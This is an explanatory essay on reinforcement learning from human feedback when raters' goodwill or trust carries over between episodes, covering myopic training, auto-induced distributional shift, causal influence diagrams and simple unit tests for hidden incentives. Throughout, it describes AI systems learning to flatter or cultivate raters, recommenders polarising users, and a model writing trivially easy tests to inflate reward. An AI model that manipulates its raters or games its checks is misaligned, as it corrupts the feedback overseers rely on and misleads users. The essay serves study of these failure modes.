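# Rater state that persists across training episodes, and auto-induced distributional shift

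## Human feedback, episodes and short-sighted learners

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgements. People rate the system's outputs, and a training program adjusts the system to make outputs like the well-rated ones more likely. The usual mathematical account of the method treats each judgement as if it came from a fresh, unchanged person, but the outputs real raters have already seen can change how they judge later ones. Suppose a woman spends a week marking a chatbot's answers out of ten, and many of the answers open by complimenting her question. By Friday she has come to like the chatbot, and she gives 8 to an answer she would have given 6 on Monday. The Friday answer gets two extra marks because of the earlier answers, even if it contains no flattery itself.

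A *rater* is anyone whose judgements of outputs serve as the training signal. Raters include paid annotators, and users who tap a thumbs-up button if the developer trains on those taps.

### From a judgement to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply. After acting, the policy receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and training aims to maximize the total reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) place the computation of reward outside the learner. They reason that because this computation defines the task, the learner must not be able to change it at will. This is harder to accept when the reward is a person's opinion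 than when it is the score in a board game.

The simplest arrangement uses a person's score as the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes two families of methods, TAMER and COACH, in which a person scores an agent's individual actions. A user could teach an agent a backflip this way without being able to do one. But a deep-learning agent can need weeks of play to learn an Atari game, and scoring every move takes too much human time to be practical. Leike and colleagues therefore prefer to fit a second model, called a *reward model*, to a collection of human judgements. It predicts how a person would rate a new output, and the agent trains against those predictions.

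Most RLHF for language models has followed that plan. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model for InstructGPT, whose methods it reused for ChatGPT, and 31,000 for the final optimisation. Some newer algorithms skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. RLHF is now used alongside training on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without a rater.

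Developers sometimes add signals from ordinary users. When OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of several changes, including the use of these clicks.

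How does a number change a model? REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the plainest of the *policy-gradient* methods, and it works like this. The policy produces an output by chance, according to its current probabilities. The output gets a reward, r. The program subtracts a baseline, b, for instance the average reward of a batch of outputs. It also works out which small shift in the model's parameters would make that same output more probable. Then it shifts the parameters:

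change in parameters = learning rate × (r − b) × direction that makes the output more likely

An output becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline, and less likely if r − b is negative. The calculation doesn't include the rater's reason for the score. If the rater gives an answer 8 on Friday against a baseline of 6, the update favors that answer by the same amount whether or not it deserved the 8.

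### Episodes, resets and the discount factor

An *episode* is a self-contained stretch of interaction, such as one game or one trip through a maze. When it ends, a *reset* returns the environment to a standard starting state or to one drawn at random from a standard set. Sutton and Barto write that "the next episode begins independently of how the previous one ended". In one of their examples, a pole balanced on a cart goes back to vertical after every fall. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone use the phrase "unconnected episodes" for the same idea when writing about agents that learn from rewards given by people.

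In the usual RLHF set-up for language models, Lambert counts one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. The next prompt comes from a dataset, and the reply has no influence on which prompt that is. The text therefore resets between episodes, but nothing in the set-up resets the rater, who judges the next reply with whatever she now believes, likes, trusts or feels. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate an action. *Rater state* is a shorter name for it. A reward model slows its effect because the model stays fixed until the developers collect new judgements and fit it again.

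When an episode has many steps, or the interaction never ends, the designer has to decide how much later rewards should count. The *discount factor*, written γ and set somewhere between 0 and 1, settles this. The learner's objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards with each one shrunk according to its distance in the future:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A discount factor γ of 0.9 gives the third reward 81 per cent of its full weight. If γ is 0, the agent counts only the first reward, R₁, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". They warn that maximising immediate reward can reduce access to later rewards and so lower the total.

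Suppose a complimentary opening lowers the rater's mark for an answer by one, because she finds it padded, but raises each of her next two marks by one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the compliment's total value is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = +0.71, so training that counts all three marks will encourage it. Training will discourage it if γ is below about 0.62, as at γ = 0, where its value is −1.

RLHF for language models usually sets γ to 1, which means no discounting, but the learner is still short-sighted if the episode is one reply long, because there is no later reward to discount. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) treats a discount factor of zero and a horizon of one step as equivalent. A learner is therefore *myopic* if its update rule uses only the reward of the present step or episode, however the designer arranges this. Carroll and colleagues list RLHF for language models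 among the myopic set-ups, though they add that it is often not obvious whether a system is truly myopic.

The flattered rater's generous mark on Friday enters the update for Friday's answer. The update for Monday's answer, which contained the compliment, took place on Monday using Monday's mark, and the rule has no term that credits that answer with the increase in Friday's mark.

### The argument that myopia protects the rater

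Many researchers have drawn a reassuring conclusion from this. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Influence on a rater pays off later. Changing what she believes or likes raises the marks of future outputs, and the output that does the changing gains nothing by it.
2. A myopic learner's updates leave out all later reward.
3. So training gives a myopic learner no reason to influence the rater.

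Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that myopic agents have no incentive to accept a loss now for a later benefit, and so might be less prone to faults that benefit the agent only after several steps. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the same point about auto-induced distributional shift, which is any change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. The paper states that "myopic learners have no incentives to cause distributional shift", since such a shift can improve only future performance.

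Farquhar and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. They say that an agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. An ordinary reinforcement learner has control incentives over the present state and reward and all later ones, while a learner under their method, which optimises each step separately, has them over only the present state and reward. They derive this from a diagram of what the objective depends on, so the result applies to an agent that actually optimises the myopic objective. It does not establish whether a given training process produces such an agent.

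Their experimental results also favour the argument. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Under myopic training, it earned less measured reward and wrote better code. This is good evidence that cutting later reward out of the update can remove a two-step trick. No human rater took part, though, so the experiment provides no evidence about what people carry from one episode to the next. The researchers also found that multi-step tricks can come back despite myopic optimisation when the approval used as reward depends on how things actually turned out.

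Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), similarly recommends myopic training because it leaves considerably less room to exploit flaws in the reward, but acknowledges that it reduces performance. Leike and colleagues had traced this loss to the learner's inability to connect a late success to an early action. The person giving feedback then has to judge each action's long-term value, and the learner is unlikely to find good strategies that this person would not have recognised.

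The argument also covers only influence that is rewarded later, as its defenders acknowledge. Flattery that wins a better mark for the very answer it appears in is rewarded under any discount factor, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot fix it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a myopic recommender always picks because the click comes at once and the loss of trust comes afterwards. A recommender with a longer horizon would take that loss into account. OpenAI gave a similar diagnosis of its GPT-4o update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction from then on. That may well be the right response to flattery that is rewarded immediately, but it gives up some of the protection that myopia was meant to provide against slower kinds of influence. A designer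 who worries about both therefore has no obviously safe horizon to choose.

For influence that brings a gain only in later episodes, the reassurance rests on two premises. The first, part of the definition of an episode, is that the rater starts each episode afresh. The second, unstated in the move from step 2 to step 3, is that a myopic update rule yields myopic behaviour. Either premise would be enough by itself, so the danger arises only where both fail. If raters did reset, Monday's compliments would not improve Friday's ratings, and no training method could pick up a later gain. If a myopic rule always led to myopic behaviour, the gain would exist, but the policy would never learn to exploit it.

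The flattered rater shows how the premise about fresh raters could fail. Krueger and colleagues also cast some doubt on the premise about update rules, which looks safer and almost true by definition. They warn that myopia is "non-trivial to implement". In their experiments, learners with a discount factor of zero sometimes learned behaviour that was rewarded only at the next step. This happened, for instance, when population-based training, which copies the best of many learners over the worst, ran on top of the ordinary updates. If a rater's beliefs, tastes or trust last from one episode into the next, which training procedures will favour outputs that shift her later feedback, even though the learner's update rule counts only immediate reward?

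## A rater whose state carries over

The story of the flattered rater doesn't specify what the model loses by giving compliments or how fast their effect wears off. An example with made-up numbers for both can show the arithmetic.

Let a rater's score for an answer be

rating = quality + m

where m is her goodwill towards the system, which starts at zero. In each episode the system writes either a plain answer or a "cultivating" one, padded with warmth. The padding makes the answer worse, so she marks it down by c = 0.2. Once she has marked it, though, she likes the system slightly more, and her goodwill rises by b = 0.1. Part of her goodwill fades before the next episode. The share that survives is the *carry-over*, k:

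next episode's m = k × (present m + 0.1 if the answer was cultivating)

One cultivating answer therefore adds bk to the next rating, bk² to the one after that, and so on, for a total of bk/(1 − k). Cultivation produces a net gain in the long run only if this total exceeds the loss c, which happens when k is greater than c/(b + c) = 0.2/0.3, or two thirds.

| Carry-over k | Cost now | Total gain in later ratings | Net effect |
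|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The expression bk/(1 − k) is also the level at which goodwill settles if the system cultivates in every episode. With k = 0.8, that level is 0.4. Ratings are then 0.2 higher than they would be for plain answers, even though the answers are 0.2 worse, so a developer who watched only the ratings would see an improvement.

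The gain accumulates slowly. With k = 0.8, one cultivating answer adds 0.080, 0.064, 0.051 and 0.041 to the next four ratings, and the total passes 0.2 only with the fourth. So the plain answer is better over a horizon of four episodes or fewer.

If later ratings are also discounted by a factor γ per episode, γk replaces k, and cultivation is worthwhile only if γk exceeds two thirds. This product is zero if the rater resets (k = 0) or the objective ignores later episodes (γ = 0). Here γ is the weight that the whole training process effectively gives to later ratings, which may differ from the discount factor in the update rule.

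The model is crude because real goodwill may not fade at a steady rate, and a rater might tire of compliments or grow suspicious of them. If she compared two answers side by side instead of scoring them, the same m would raise both and cancel out, unless her changed state favoured one style over the other. How much carries over in real people is an empirical question.

### The same case as a diagram

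A *causal influence diagram* can show whether influencing the rater could help the agent at all, even without numerical values. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives*. The diagrams contain three types of node: a decision node for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it maximises, and structure nodes (often called chance nodes) for everything else. An arrow into a decision node marks information the agent has when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node affects the second. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

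In a diagram of two episodes of the goodwill example, the first answer is the decision node. One arrow runs from it to the answer's quality, and another from the quality to the first rating. The first answer also has an arrow to the rater's goodwill in the second episode, which has an arrow to the second rating. Her initial goodwill affects the first rating too, but the answer can't change it because it was already set before the answer.

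Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if controlling that variable would be a means to more utility. The incentive exists if the agent's expected utility would change were it able to set the variable as if it had made a different decision, while everything else its decision affects stayed the same. They prove that, in a diagram with one decision, at least one choice of numbers creates such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node.

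By this test, there is no incentive to influence the rater's goodwill in the second episode if she resets between episodes, because the arrow from the first answer to her later goodwill disappears. There is also no incentive if she doesn't reset but utility covers only the present episode. The first answer still changes her goodwill, but the second rating no longer counts as utility, so the path through her goodwill doesn't lead to utility.

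Everitt and colleagues note that a single decision in the diagram can represent the choice of a whole policy. If the decision is the policy that writes every answer, and utility is the sum of all the ratings, then a path runs from the policy to the first answer, to goodwill in the second episode, and then to the second rating. This reverses the earlier conclusion, although nothing about the rater has changed.

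Cultivating would still raise a policy's score if only the tenth rating counted instead of the sum. By then the rater's goodwill depends on nine earlier answers from the same policy, and with k = 0.8 a policy that always cultivates would score about 0.15 more than one that never does. The conclusion therefore depends on the selection process. The first diagram describes a rule that adjusts each answer by that answer's own rating, and the second describes a process that compares whole policies after many episodes.

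Long interactions need a compromise between these diagrams. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat the present action as the only decision and fill in later ones with the policy the agent expects to follow. Their diagram has a separate chain of nodes for "delicate" state, meaning state that is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They point out that leaving this state out of the reward formula does not remove the incentive to manipulate it, because it can affect things the formula includes.

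*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to engage with an article on federal politics. The causal diagram therefore needs a node for the user's hidden interests. One path runs from a recommendation to those interests, then to later clicks and later reward, even though the reward formula includes only clicks.

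However, a path is weak evidence about behaviour. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot be used to compare the strengths of different incentives, and Kasirzadeh and Evans treat the incentive as necessary but not sufficient for a trained recommender to manipulate its users. In the goodwill example at k = 0.5, an instrumental control incentive exists because goodwill would add 0.1 to later ratings if the system could get it without giving anything up. But the system has to give up 0.2 to get it, so the best policy does not seek it.

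### Reward functions that change with the rater

To find out when influence is worth its price, the model needs numbers for the rater as well as arrows. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions move it between states and one fixed reward function scores each move. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

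- a set of states, S, such as the texts of possible conversations;
- a set of cognitive states of the person, Θ, each written θ;
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state and the next θ from the present state, θ and action;
- a family of reward functions, R_θ, one for each cognitive state.

In the goodwill example, θ is the rater's goodwill m, and R_θ is quality plus m. The transition function adds 0.1 after a cultivating answer and then multiplies by k.

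Since the same answer can now receive several scores, the designer has to decide whose score counts, which could be that of the rater as she was at the start, as she is at the end, or as she is at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Among them, *real-time reward* adds up ordinary ratings as they come in, scoring each step with the reward function the person has at that step.

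Real-time reward can favour an action that the person dislikes in every cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues construct a case with two cognitive states. In one, the person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and in the other she gives them 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both, but influence puts or keeps her in the more generous state, so the policy with the highest total influences her at every step except the last. The goodwill example has the same structure. The rater marks the plain answer 0.2 higher at every level of goodwill, but with k = 0.8 the long-run total favours cultivation. If a developer asked her at any time which type of answer deserves the higher mark, her reply would not reveal the problem.

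Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. The reward function's *natural evolution* is how the person's reward function would develop under that policy. An objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if every policy optimal for it makes the reward function develop differently from its natural evolution. If plain answers count as inaction, the goodwill example has no such incentive at k = 0.5, because the best policy never cultivates, but it does have one at k = 0.8 if the horizon is long enough.

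This definition is stricter than an instrumental control incentive because it accounts for what the agent gives up to exert influence, but looser because it includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards an agent only for acting at random, and random behaviour happens to change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence, while Everitt and colleagues do not, because the changed preferences earn the agent no reward. The broader definition suits someone who cares about any effect on the person. But when training favours an output because of the feedback it brings later, the path from rater state to reward is essential. Inaction is also hard to define. In their recommender example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

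### How the horizon changes the incentive

Some researchers recommended short horizons to prevent influence, while others found influence at a horizon of one step or proposed longer horizons to prevent it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

More kinds of influence are possible when a rater's state carries over between training episodes. If a change in the rater's beliefs takes ten steps, an agent trained with a horizon of five steps can never bring it about when the rater's state resets after each episode.

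A longer horizon also leaves more time to make up for an initial loss. In one of their examples, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first conspiracy item at −100, but each later one at +100 because his views have changed. Converting him is therefore worthwhile once the horizon reaches three steps. The five-episode wait in the goodwill example is the same effect.

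And it brings delayed costs into view, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait, which can make influence less attractive.

These effects can work against each other within a single case. Carroll and colleagues describe a setting where doing nothing earns 1 at every step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by one each step after that. Influence is impossible at a horizon of one step. At longer horizons it is possible, but it earns more in total than doing nothing only when the horizon is between six and fifteen steps. A designer who found no influence at a horizon of five steps therefore could not conclude that ten was safe, and one who found it at ten could remove it by either shortening or lengthening the horizon.

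For one class of cases they prove that a long enough horizon always creates an incentive. The conditions of their Theorem 1 are narrow:

- The DR-MDP is finite, and each action has a certain outcome.
- The person has only two possible reward functions and starts with the first.
- A particular action, in a state that the agent can reach, switches her to the second, and she can never switch back.
- After the switch, some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step, in the long run, than any policy that never makes the switch.

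If all of these conditions hold, then beyond some horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person. The proof is that the agent loses a fixed amount of reward only once, in reaching and making the switch, while the gain from a higher average reward keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds that loss.

The theorem's result depends largely on the switch being permanent. In the goodwill example, a permanent switch would correspond to k = 1, where one cultivating answer raises every later rating by 0.1 and more than makes up for its initial loss after three ratings. Any positive b would then be enough. If goodwill fades, the total gain from one answer is finite and may never make up for the loss, which is why the example has a threshold and the theorem needs none for carry-over. The theorem describes optimal policies and doesn't guarantee that a particular training method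 will find them.

### Influence that pays at once and influence that pays later

Clickbait also shows a limit of myopia. A myopic recommender would still choose it, because the reward is immediate and only the user's disappointment comes later. A longer horizon doesn't remove the problem, since the same thing can happen at the last step. In a two-step version of the clickbait example, the best policy for real-time reward recommends news first and clickbait second, because the episode ends before the user's disappointment can lower any reward.

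Flattery can also raise an answer's own rating more directly, by changing the rater's state within the episode. Suppose the padded answer still loses 0.2 for quality but gains 0.3 because it increases the rater's goodwill before she marks it. Its rating then rises by 0.1. This holds for any value of k, including zero, so neither a fresh rater in every episode nor a myopic objective would remove the incentive to flatter. In the diagram, the path from the answer through goodwill to the rating lies within one episode. The recommender example of Everitt and colleagues has the same structure, since posts change a user's opinions, which then change the clicks the system counts.

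If an episode has many steps, influence can also be rewarded later in the same episode. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one after another, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each episode starts with a new user drawn from five types, so changes in opinion don't carry over to the next episode. By design, articles from the opposing side make these users more likely to click on articles from their own side. The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

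For left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing mostly centrist and left-wing articles to identify their leanings. It then recommended mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked but which made them more likely to click on left-wing articles afterwards. It exploited every other type of user in a similar way, except centrists. The polarisation effect was built into the experiment and much simplified, so the results provide no evidence about real audiences. But they show that a perfect reset between episodes does not prevent this sort of influence.

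The cultivating answer in the main example is different, because it lowers its own rating and gains only from later episodes. Knowing that a system flatters its raters isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart. One would also need to know whether the flattery raises the rating of the answer that contains it.

YouTube tested longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues consider the test a success. But they warn that a system with a longer horizon might learn to encourage addictive use, which takes many steps to establish. They say it is still an open empirical question whether deployed recommenders learn such long-term strategies.

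### A changed rater or a different set of raters

So far the ratings have risen because one person changed. They can also rise because the mix of raters changes. Suppose half of a chatbot's raters are strict and the other half rate every answer one point higher. If padded answers drive the strict raters away, the average rating rises by half a point, before any deduction for padding, even though no rater's goodwill has changed.

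Krueger and colleagues connect this distinction to two standard terms in machine learning. *Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, which here means a change in who the users are. For example, inflammatory articles might attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. *Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and the right response, which here means a change in what a given user likes. In their example, a fake news story seems more accurate to people who have already seen it. A recommender's own outputs can cause both shifts, and either can make users' clicks easier to predict.

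In a causal influence diagram, the rater's preferences and the choice of who gives feedback lie on separate paths from an output to later feedback. In their recommender model, Farquhar and colleagues give users' preferences and users' loyalty to the service separate nodes. Greater loyalty makes a user more likely to appear in the next sample. They treat preferences as delicate and allow the system to influence loyalty, assuming that a service may earn loyalty by being good but shouldn't try to change what people like. That is reasonable when loyalty follows quality, but less so when a service ends up with loyal users by driving the critical ones away.

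The carry-over k describes only how earlier outputs affect later ratings through one person's state. Earlier outputs may also affect who remains to give ratings. A researcher could test the same raters every week, find k close to zero, and still miss a strong effect of this second kind. Using a new rater for every episode would remove the effect through a single person's memory, but the second effect would remain if people decide whether to become raters based on what the system has already produced.

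## Incentives that are present but hidden, and how to test for them

Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* (ADS) for a shift in the data caused by the learner's own outputs. Compliments that soften a rater and padded answers that drive strict raters away both cause ADS. If a crash-prediction program trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, its data have also shifted, but this isn't ADS because the program didn't cause the snow.

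ADS is sometimes what the designers want. When a car's collision alarm works, drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen, so its predictions turn out false. A news recommender also alters its own data if it changes what readers like and so predicts their clicks better. Krueger and colleagues separate the two cases by the designers' goal. The alarm was meant to reduce collisions, while the recommender was meant to predict readers' existing interests. Judging by accuracy alone would get both cases wrong, because the alarm would look like a failure and the recommender like a success.

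They also cite a medical model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk score. These patients had done well because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If doctors relied on the score and treated them less aggressively, the prediction would become false, as with the collision alarm, but in this case patients would be harmed.

*Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, used the abbreviation HIDS for these incentives. The term "auto-induced" came later, in the longer paper that Krueger and colleagues posted in September 2020.

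### Present, revealed, hidden and pursued

A learner can be in a position to gain from ADS without ever learning to cause it. Krueger and colleagues therefore describe an incentive for a behaviour in four ways:

- It is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, such as reward or accuracy.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance.
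- It is *hidden* from a learner that would not, even with unlimited capacity and training.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually shows the behaviour.

Whether an incentive is present depends on the environment and the performance measure, but whether it is hidden also depends on how the learner is trained. If two developers use the same task and reward but train their systems differently, the incentive might be hidden from one system and revealed to the other. Causal influence diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues show only which incentives are present.

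Krueger and colleagues don't always keep to their own definitions. They say that myopic learners have no incentive to cause auto-induced distributional shift, which would make the incentive absent, but they mark it as present in their diagram of myopic reinforcement learning. Their terms are consistent if "performance" means the total over a whole run, regardless of how much of that total the update rule counts. Under that reading, the incentive to cultivate the rater is present in the goodwill example with a carry-over of 0.8, and a myopic update rule may hide it.

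A system may also not pursue an incentive that has been revealed. For example, a recommender might gain by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, but it may be too difficult to work out which articles would drive them away, or the recommender may gain more by changing the interests of the users who stay.

A withheld test set is an example of a hidden incentive. Developers usually keep some data out of training and use it to score the finished model. A model that had memorised the test answers would score higher, so the incentive to fit them is present, but the learner never sees those answers and cannot learn to exploit them. This protection depends on the whole procedure, including how the developer chooses between models. If a developer trains a thousand models and keeps the one with the best test score, the choice favours a model that happens to suit the quirks of the test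 set, even though no model ever saw it. Krueger and colleagues warn of this kind of accident when they call hiding incentives potentially brittle. A developer who doesn't know what is hiding an incentive may reveal it through a change that looks harmless.

Hiding or removing an incentive is also different from forbidding the behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change a reader's politics may still change them by accident. A designer could try to prevent this by rewarding the recommender for keeping her politics as they are, but the recommender would then gain by withholding a good argument that might change her mind. Krueger and colleagues often prefer the system with no incentive either way, even though it allows accidental influence, because they don't want to block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

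### Why the tests are so simple

Suppose a researcher trains a recommender and finds that it doesn't drive users away. The incentive to do so might be hidden, but the model might also be too small, the training too short, or the result a matter of luck. To rule out these other explanations, Krueger and colleagues built two environments so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments *unit tests*, a software engineering term for checks on one small part of a program.

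Each test environment offers an intended way to perform well and another way that works only by changing the learner's later data. A learner fails if it uses the second way. The tests evaluate training algorithms by the behaviour they produce when starting from scratch. A failure proves that the algorithm can reveal such an incentive, but a pass is weaker evidence about a large system, because a richer environment may offer opportunities that the small test environment lacks.

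### A prediction that quiets the next target

In the supervised test, the learner receives no input and predicts two random numbers at each step. One of them, y₂, always has mean 0 and variance 1. The other, y₁, also has mean 0, but its variance depends on a hidden switch. With the switch on, the variance is σ². With it off, y₁ is always exactly 0. The learner turns the switch off for the next step by predicting more than 0.5 for y₂. Any lower prediction turns it on. (The introduction to the paper swaps the two numbers, but the formal description has them this way round.)

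The loss is the squared error. If a number y has mean 0 and variance v, the expected squared error of a prediction p is

E[(y − p)²] = v + p²

At any single step, then, the best prediction for both numbers is 0. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the present error, and it removes σ² from the error on y₁ at the next step. A learner that always makes the same predictions has these expected errors once the switch has settled:

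| Prediction for y₂ | Error on y₂ | Error on y₁ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ² | 1 + σ² |
| just over 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The trick therefore reduces total error if σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, the total falls from 2 to 1.25. If the next step's error is discounted by a factor γ, the condition becomes γσ² > 0.25, which can't hold for a learner with γ = 0. Krueger and colleagues don't report the value of σ² they used, although the test depends on it. If σ² were 0.25 or less, there would be no incentive to hide, so passing the test would not show that a learner ignores hidden incentives.

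A Talks.cam notice (2019) for a Cambridge reading group on the workshop paper gives an everyday example. An agent that predicts when someone will want coffee learns that she drinks it in the morning. When she tries to sleep in, the agent wakes her, which makes its prediction correct. The deliberately bad guess about y₂ in the unit test corresponds to waking her.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

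The other test uses reinforcement learning and is closer to the problem of the flattered rater. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version of Krueger and colleagues there is only one player, and its opponent is the move it made one step earlier. The rewards are:

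| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's current score by half a point in either row, and having cooperated at the previous step raises it by one point in either column. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile for any learner whose discount factor is above 1/2. The learners in the test have a discount factor of 0, so the designers intend them to always defect.

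The long-run average can be worked out for a policy that cooperates with probability q at every step. The previous move was cooperative with probability q, which contributes q points on average. The present move costs q/2 on average, and every step carries a fixed deduction of 1/2. So

average reward = q − q/2 − 1/2 = (q − 1)/2

The average rises steadily as a policy cooperates more often, from −1/2 if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates. Selecting a learner for its average over many steps would therefore favor cooperation.

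With a rater, "cooperate" means writing a cultivating answer, which she marks down by half a point, and "defect" means writing a plain one. A cultivating answer also puts her in a generous mood, so she adds a point to the next answer, whichever kind it is. The system cooperates with its future self by accepting a lower score now in return for a higher one next time. Her generosity lasts for exactly one episode, whereas goodwill in the earlier example built up and faded gradually. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it has learned to improve the rater's mood for the next episode, which a discount factor of zero was supposed to prevent.

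Krueger and colleagues also varied β, the immediate effect of cooperating on reward, which is −1/2 in the main test. The long-run average reward is (1 + β)q − 1/2, so present and later reward conflict whenever β is between −1 and 0. At β = 0, cooperating doesn't change present reward. At positive values it increases present reward, so even a perfectly myopic learner should cooperate. These variants serve as baselines that help separate a real bias towards later reward from randomness or optimisation problems.

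### Why plain gradient learners pass

The ordinary versions of both learners passed, almost never acting on the hidden incentive. In the prediction test, Krueger and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions after each step in the direction that would have reduced that step's error. In the prisoner's dilemma, they used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero.

The reason is easiest to see in the prediction test. Each update moves the prediction for y₂ part of the way towards the latest value of y₂, and those values average 0. The current prediction for y₂ has no effect on the current y₁, so the update gives it no credit for turning off the switch. A prediction may still exceed 0.5 by chance, as it would about 31 per cent of the time for a learner that repeated the last value of y₂. This shows why the definition of a revealed incentive requires more than chance.

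In the prisoner's dilemma, the policy is a single adjustable number, the probability of defecting. The learner doesn't observe its previous move. If that move was cooperative, the learner gets the extra point whether it now cooperates or defects. REINFORCE therefore credits the point to whichever action the learner takes next, which on average favours neither action. The only remaining effect is the half point the learner loses by cooperating, which pushes the policy towards defection at every step.

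A learner that passes this test gets an average reward of about −1/2, although 0 was available. It therefore scores worse on the developer's own measure than a learner that fails, even though it behaves as intended. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies the ends a designer wants, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means.

Passing results on the test are fragile, because changing the training method can turn them into failures. Population-based training produced failures, and in some runs so did replacing REINFORCE with a myopic form of Q-learning.

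### Since 2020

These are toy results, and the learners in the basic tests have one or two adjustable numbers. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has published code to repeat parts of the prisoner's-dilemma experiment, but the evidence has grown slowly. *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 forum post, said its author knew of no demonstration of non-myopic behaviour without meta-learning, an outer process that tunes how learners learn. In reply, a commenter cited the Q-learning result from the same 2020 paper.

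The term ADS is used more widely than the tests. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists ADS as a source of distributional shift, alongside gaps in the training data. The remedies it describes include distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well under the worst of a set of small changes in its data. That may help a model cope with a shift, but a learner can still gain by causing one.

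No one seems to have published a run of either unit test on a large language model. If a researcher only described the game in a prompt, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might cooperate by imitating people who plan ahead. Fine-tuning the model as it plays the game, with a myopic update rule, would match the unit tests more closely.

A language model might also reason during the test in a way that the small learners did not. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that always presses gets −9 per episode once the penalties begin, and one that never presses gets 0. An agent that values only the present episode should apparently press, but it may refrain if it assumes that its predecessor reasoned as it does. In that case, if it presses, its predecessor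 probably pressed too and left it a penalty.

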